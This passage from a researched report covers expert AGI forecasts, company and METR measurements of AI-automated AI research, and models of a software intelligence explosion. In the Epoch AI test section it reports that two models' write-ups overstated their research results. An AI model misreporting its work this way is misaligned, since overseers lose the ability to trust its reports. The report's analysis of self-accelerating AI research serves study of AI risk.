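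The evidence that unfamiliarity with safety concepts explains skepticism about catastrophic risks is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their work, so they may account for much of the correlation. Field also gave respondents one of four short passages to read, and even strong warnings about advanced AI barely changed their opinions. One short passage can teach only a little, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause, one would expect at least a modest effect.

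More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a motive to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. This probably explains public announcements better than it explains the interviews, in which company researchers spoke anonymously and many described automated research as dangerous. Field also reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of that automation, which they would be unlikely to do if their only aim were to attract investment. Still, anonymity doesn't remove the influence of working every day towards a goal that colleagues and managers think is achievable.

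Academics face pressure in the other direction. Participant 13 called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and Participant 18, a PhD student, said that anyone who raised the subject risked seeming like a crackpot. Participant 7, at a company, thought academics feared losing funding. These norms are partly a reasonable response to decades of broken promises about AI. They may be weakening, since a leading machine-learning conference hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

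Social pressure and self-selection can explain why a group holds a view without showing whether the view is right. Since the interviews, the speed of AI's progress in programming has been closer to what the company researchers who trusted the trend expected. The academics' more specific doubt, that AI would struggle to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing, has held up better so far.

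## Forecasts from the LEAP panel, and how the choice of respondents changes them

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, questions the same people about once a month, so it can show how individuals change their minds, which one-off surveys and interviews can't. In spring 2026 its median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. About two months earlier, a group of leaders in AI safety had given a median of 2033. The two forecasts were made too close together for the passage of time to explain much of the 17-year gap, so most of it must come from who answered and what they were asked.

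### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The team looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. It found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and industry staff through their work on large models or their jobs at well-funded AI companies. Most of the policy specialists work at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings.

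More than half of these experts are therefore not AI researchers by AI Impacts' definition. This may not matter much, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four categories, few of them statistically significant. The interviews, by contrast, showed a divide between company and university researchers. But the panel's industry category is a poor test of what people at the leading companies think, because only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

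The team's full candidate lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed a survey. The other panellists presumably came from the 172 people whom invitees recommended. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. The overall results hardly changed when the team gave this last group's answers less weight to correct for its overrepresentation.

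LEAP also has 60 "superforecasters", whom the institute chose for their accuracy, not their knowledge of AI. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence research agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys. Each survey has five or six questions, which take the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. Prizes for accuracy give panellists a reason to report what they believe, at least on questions that the institute can settle soon.

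### Three scenarios for 2030

The first survey described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The experts' average figures were 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario between them.

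Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but they had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why a forecast of that vote can differ from a belief about AI. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 16% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote for rapid progress is then 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%, or about 23%.

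The institute corrected its wording. It had asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. That aim is reasonable, but the question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question instead. The 23% probably mixes two kinds of answer and is more likely to overstate the experts' belief in rapid progress than to understate it.

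*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario amounts to AGI or nearly so. This goes too far, because in that scenario robots still need occasional human guidance and AI only assists people. But Murphy and colleagues describe the scenario as a plateau near current levels, although no robot in 2025 could reliably do the chores it includes. Panellists who expected less progress had no matching scenario, and offering only ambitious scenarios may push estimates up.

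### The questions on AI research

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the fourth LEAP survey to gather forecasts about AI research that improves AI and so might lead to an explosion of capabilities. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents the main results. Panellists addressed the subject indirectly, by predicting scores on a programming test, hiring at technology companies, company valuations and the construction of data centres.

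The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment under the post, this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the earlier leading models one each. One good result on such a short test is weak evidence about AI in general, though it came four to five years earlier than forecast.

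Panellists have also underestimated AI on other measurable abilities. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year after the institute published those figures. In a September 2025 paper, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI's progress on three older tests. These errors are some reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, but test questions and mathematical proofs have been much easier for AI than whole jobs.

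The economic forecasts suggest that the typical expert doesn't expect an intelligence explosion to have transformed the industry by 2030. The median expert predicted that the leading AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee by then, about 40% more than in 2025. Global capacity in very large data centres would reach 92 gigawatts, up from 36 in 2024. That forecast is within the range the International Energy Agency had already projected.

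### AGI dates in spring 2026, and how far opinions moved

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A footnote to the same post gives a looser definition that leaves out the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation.

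Panellists again predicted a vote, giving the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would occur if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

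The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. If we include it, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 60%, so an even chance falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different people. Comparing the 2050 date with another survey's unconditional date makes the panel look more optimistic than it is.

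To see how opinions had changed, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's overall impact by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between experts and the public in the second round was 0.81, about four times the experts' rise of 0.20 over the nine months.

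That comparison ended in May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so it can't show how the panel reacted to the mathematical results of late 2026. The next two surveys covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth, which asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy. The tenth, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked what rapid progress might bring, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy, so those forecasts don't show how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is.

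Other forecasters changed direction during the same period. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracks when well-known forecasters expect AGI and found that most of them moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Two surveys a year apart could therefore miss both shifts.

### The leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed people who planned to attend. The 59 who agreed to publication were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, compared with 5% for a similar outcome in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

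| Group | When asked | What had to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to take over more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations, in the view of most panellists | 2050 if it comes before 2100, or the late 2050s overall |

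The summit's guest list favors people who forecast early AGI dates, even though nobody chose the guests by their forecasts. A person who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career on preventing an AI catastrophe, and so is unlikely to be invited. Among the guests, those with earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). This correlation can't show how much selecting for concern affects the dates, because almost everyone in the sample was already concerned.

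Company leaders are another selected group. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that in January 2025 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026. The safety leaders' median date for a 25% chance was 2030, and the LEAP experts' was 2039, assuming AGI arrives this century. 80,000 Hours thinks company leaders can see the next generation of AI best, but notes that their definition of AGI is unclear. Selection is also a problem among forecasters with good records, because some groups of them, such as Samotsvety, consist of people with a particular interest in AI.

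### How much comes from selection, and how much from the date

The fastest change in the AI Impacts series was the 13-year shift between summer 2022 and October 2023. At that pace, the two or three months between the safety leaders' survey and LEAP's would account for about two years of the 17-year gap. LEAP's experts also gave the later date even though they answered second, when well-known forecasters were moving their dates earlier. If both groups had answered in the same week, the gap would probably have been slightly wider.

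The definitions are harder to adjust for because their differences have opposite effects on the date. The safety leaders' definition included physical work, and one of them would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. LEAP's definition left out physical work, which should have made its date earlier, but it also required a product on sale, success in every non-physical occupation and the agreement of most of the panel. The safety leaders only had to judge what would be feasible. Nobody has measured how many years LEAP's extra conditions add, and in the AI Impacts surveys a change of wording shifted the date by decades.

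Selection probably still explains much of the difference. None of the 59 safety leaders gave a date after 2045, while at least half of LEAP's experts gave 2050 or later. Broad ties to effective altruism don't seem enough to explain this, since giving panellists with those ties less weight hardly changed LEAP's results. However, that check covered the first three surveys, not the question about AGI dates. The summit's guests may differ in some narrower way, such as having made the danger from AI their life's work.

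The first and last rows of the table come from different people answering different questions. Researchers said 2047 in 2023 and LEAP's experts said 2050 in 2026, but the later date doesn't show that experts became more cautious over two and a half years of rapid progress. The experts whom LEAP followed over nine months came to expect more from AI.

A fair test would draw random samples from several lists, such as conference authors, staff of the leading companies, economists and people who work in AI safety. Everyone would answer in the same month, and half of each group would receive one definition of AGI and half the other. Differences between groups that saw the same definition would then come from who they are, and differences between the two halves of a group would come from the wording. Asking the same people again a year later would show how their answers had changed. The organisers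 would also need to pay enough to get most invitees to reply, because with a 7% response rate from every list, they couldn't tell whether people who expect AGI soon were more likely to take part.

LEAP could easily do part of this by publishing its AGI dates separately for panellists with and without ties to effective altruism, and by asking summit attendees its question once. It could also ask more directly about self-improvement. METR (2025) describes a pilot study with the institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. People who expect AGI in 2033 and people who expect it in 2060 can both answer that question, so asking it would show whether the two groups also disagree about what happens after AI can do the research.

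## What AI companies and outside testers have measured about automated AI research

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published measurements of how much AI contributes to their research. AI writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, and the company's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind also uses AI to write most of its code but found no significant speed-up in its progress. Outside testers have also looked for a speed-up. The main difficulty is separating AI's contribution from the effects of more computing power, new training methods and human research.

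### From writing code to faster progress

The figures measure three different things: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster researchers work with its help, and how much faster AI improves. AI can do a large share of the work without making AI progress much faster.

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 hours: 40 to write code, 10 to review it, and 50 to choose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. AI then does 90% of the coding, leaving the team 4 hours of it. Reviewing takes 20 hours instead of 10, because people have to check code they did not write. The project now takes 74 hours, so the team works about 1.35 times as fast. Suppose also that half of AI progress comes from research like this and half from computing power, which keeps growing at its old pace. Overall progress is then 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5, or about 1.18 times as fast.

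These numbers are invented, but the estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* show a similar pattern, with engineering sped up 1.6 times and AI progress overall about 1.15 times. Human code review is also a real constraint, and The Decoder reports that it has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

In this example, the research half would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. Faster coding alone could not achieve that, because even if coding took no time and reviewing took no longer than before, the project would still need 60 hours, a speed-up of 1.67 times.

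### The share of the work

Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026), which draws on the company's filing to go public. The share rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

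The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, so an engineer's daily output in 2024 was only about 2% of what it is now. Most of Claude's code must therefore be code that nobody would have written before, and some of it is probably worth much less.

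Another Anthropic measure comes closer to research. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude had led 26% of its research and development the month before, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take a human, and that Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The ratings come partly from Claude itself. A rater that was always too generous would make the level too high, but it could not by itself produce the rise. The cut-off at "most" is a bigger reason for caution about the trend. If Claude went from doing 45% of a typical task to doing 55%, the index could jump even though the model had improved only a little.

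Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which the 2025 interviewees often expected to be harder for AI than carrying out ideas. It compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is some evidence that judgement is improving too, though choosing the next step in a project somebody else has planned is easier than planning the project.

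OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete delegated research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so the rates may have risen simply because researchers learned what to delegate.

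An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company calculated its success rates for January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. If many of those were failures, the true rates would be lower. Apparent success can also be misleading. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

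The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This matters for a feedback loop because, as AI speeds up some steps, the steps it does badly take up a growing share of researchers' time. OpenAI makes the same point in its September report and expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour, but still very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

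AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026).

### How much faster researchers work

The best-designed study of this question is now out of date. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Edge's *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Because METR decided at random when the developers could use AI, differences between the tasks are unlikely to explain the result.

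The trial did not concern AI research, and the tools have changed greatly since. METR's follow-up had covered about 300 tasks from about 40 developers by November 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents the new data as evidence of AI speeding developers up rather than slowing them down. Such trials get harder to run as AI improves, because they need people who are willing to do part of their work without it.

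Companies mostly ask their staff instead. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees, and the median estimate was that its best models made them produce about four times as much, according to VibeCodeHQ. OpenAI asked how much of their team's headcount people would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer among 101 respondents was 40%. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do what the whole team did without agents, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive. The surveys covered different companies in different months, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 4 and 1.7. People are probably also more careful when asked what they would give up.

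METR (2026) criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Another approach is to infer productivity from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR research note, Kwa (2026) argued that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive.

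Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding, and that every unit of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could spend all day on the other work and finish twice as much research, but they would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that one of these assumptions is wrong. Perhaps researchers can use extra code in place of other work, and so gain more than this bottleneck allows. Or perhaps the extra code is less useful. A commenter on Kwa's note favored the second explanation, suggesting that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The later figure of 45 times makes the second explanation more plausible, because it is hard to believe that each line is still as valuable after so large an increase.

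### Tests of whole research projects

Models that succeed at separate tasks may not be able to do good research, and two outside tests in 2026 used longer projects. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

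Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one. As AI companies train on more recent text, testers will need unpublished discoveries to run such tests.

"Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis et al., July 2026) avoided that problem by using two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. Having their own answers in mind may have made these researchers strict, but they were also the people best able to spot a mistake.

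One method and two questions are a small sample. Chan and colleagues cite a case with the opposite result, in which AI systems working alone found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. AI may do best where a score quickly shows whether an idea has worked, which would help explain the different results. But a clear score is not enough, because Epoch AI's task could also be scored and the models still found little.

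These tests suggest that AI in mid-2026 could not have run the whole research loop without people. AI may still have sped up research, because in practice a human can supply the idea and leave the engineering to the agents.

### Whether AI itself is improving faster

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own progress and found no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt, its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

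In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps build its successors, which is a weak form of the idea. This claim and October's result may both be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a lot just by keeping progress steady. The situation may also have changed, since the interview came some weeks later and concerned recent gains. But October's result deserves more weight because it came from a measurement rather than an executive's opinion.

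Anthropic gave a higher estimate of its own speed-up. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version of its risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it added that exceeding twofold "seems plausible", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

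METR based its own estimate of a doubling on an investigation at Anthropic that lasted more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Including unreleased models raised the estimate, which Mowshowitz puts at about 1.7 without the latest ones.

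*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a much larger speedup than the one from coding in the invented example, which suggests either that AI helps with much more than code or that METR's guess is too high. METR had no control group, and outsiders can't check how it divided the credit because of Anthropic's redactions.

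The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by trial and error (reinforcement learning). At that time nobody credited AI agents, which were too weak to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could come from the same improvement in training, arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the explanation for OpenAI. It found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for running models. The explanation for Anthropic is a conjecture, but it fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed in late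 2025.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a larger model is a one-off gain, but the steeper slope afterwards could come from using that model for research.

Neither version shows that progress is still speeding up, as it would in a strong feedback loop. METR compared two straight lines, which can show that the pace has changed but not whether it will change again. The next year of data will be much more informative, because the pace should hold steady if the speedup was a delayed gain from reasoning models and rise further if it came from a strong loop.

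Davidson divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's result supports the first link most. He argues that if AI did not cause the acceleration, and neither hiring nor computing power for experiments grew faster, then research effort must produce more progress than people had thought, which would support the third link instead. This argument is weaker if a single discovery, such as reasoning training, caused the acceleration, because there may not be another like it. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

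### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

The most striking acceleration is in a more technical measure. Before a company trains a model to be an assistant, it trains the model to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next at position $i$, its loss over $N$ positions is

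$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model that predicted everything with certainty would have a loss ($L$) of zero. Perplexity is $e^L$, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents the company's record and argues that this kind of prediction is the source of most of a model's intelligence.

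*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed those data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to falling by about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

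A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that AI progress as a whole sped up sevenfold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes the company's loss curve and points out that loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The sevenfold figure also comes from loss on one company's code, so a model trained on more code of that kind could do better on it without improving as much elsewhere.

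The broader measures of capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested a possible reason in a research note of 5 December. It hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so two models with different losses can end up with similar scores.

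The change in loss may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a new model, Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply computing power that it had not been using well. On this account, the fast decline in loss reflects delayed progress and should slow once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks anyone proposing another explanation should rule it out first.

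Evidence from inside OpenAI fits this account for the start of the acceleration. In interviews for the company's November report, staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. AI therefore probably did not start the rapid fall in loss, but it may have begun to contribute to it.

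## Whether automated research would speed itself up: the estimates

AI already speeds up AI research, but progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, even though improvements get harder to find. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues weighed these two effects and estimated that once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimate assumes no other bottlenecks. The most serious one is probably a shortage of computing power for experiments, and the existing data can't show how much it would slow progress.

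The paper's 22 authors include three Turing Award winners, Andrew Barto, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also include Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that expressed scepticism in 2009 about an intelligence explosion. Horvitz may not have changed his mind, since the panel's report summarised a group's views, and Chan and colleagues say only that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion could happen. But the advice has changed, since part of the panel wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, while the 2026 paper urges governments to prepare for an explosion.

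Chan and colleagues consider only software and assume a fixed stock of chips. Better software can be used in research right away, but better chips usually take years to build.

### The condition for acceleration

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, for example how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let $E$ be research effort. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists apply to innovation in general:

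$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The second form gives the percentage growth rate of software. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is lower, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by less, because some of the added researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is twice as good.

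While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, better software also increases the effort. If engineers halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Effort is then proportional to software, $E = kA$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This rises as software improves only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are greater than 1. The number $r$ has the same role as recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, but researchers can estimate it from data.

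In the table, $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

| $r$ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 15.7 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days |

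If $r$ is 0.8, research gets harder faster than better software can speed it up, so progress slows. If $r$ is 1, the two effects cancel out and software keeps improving exponentially at its old pace. If $r$ is 1.4, each doubling takes about three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Physical limits would push $r$ below 1 before that happened, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before they do.

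Automation could also speed up research sharply at the start, whatever the value of $r$. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 for a researcher's day of work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, or somewhere between 2 million and 200 million if the token figure is off by a factor of ten. The AI would have to be as good as human experts and no more expensive to run than today's systems. A company that went from thousands of researchers to millions might make years of progress in months, even if $r$ were below 1 and the pace then declined.

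### How Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so estimates of $r$ come from research done by people. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, growing effort must exactly offset growing difficulty, so $r$ equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If both double every year, $r$ is 1. If software doubles every year but effort takes two years to double, $r$ is 2.

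Chan and colleagues take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses the number of published papers as a measure of effort in three areas of AI. Its central estimates are 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21), with reinforcement learning in roughly the same range (0.38 to 2.71). Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

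The number of papers is a rough measure of research effort. The Transformer, the network behind today's language models, uses an important technique from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would grow more slowly and give a higher $r$. The data on software progress are no better, because they give only one average growth rate for each area instead of a measurement for each year.

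They also estimated $r$ without relying on papers. At OpenAI, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew about threefold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. On these figures $r$ is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge a further mismatch. Existing estimates of $r$ measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gave most weight to efficiency in running models. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen quickly. Tadepalli pooled that trend with three estimates from training and estimated that efficiency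 grew about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew almost as fast. The resulting $r$ is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The central estimates lie on both sides of 1, and most of the intervals include it. The historical record is compatible with both a strong feedback loop and one that dies out.

### The tenfold speed-up within 18 months

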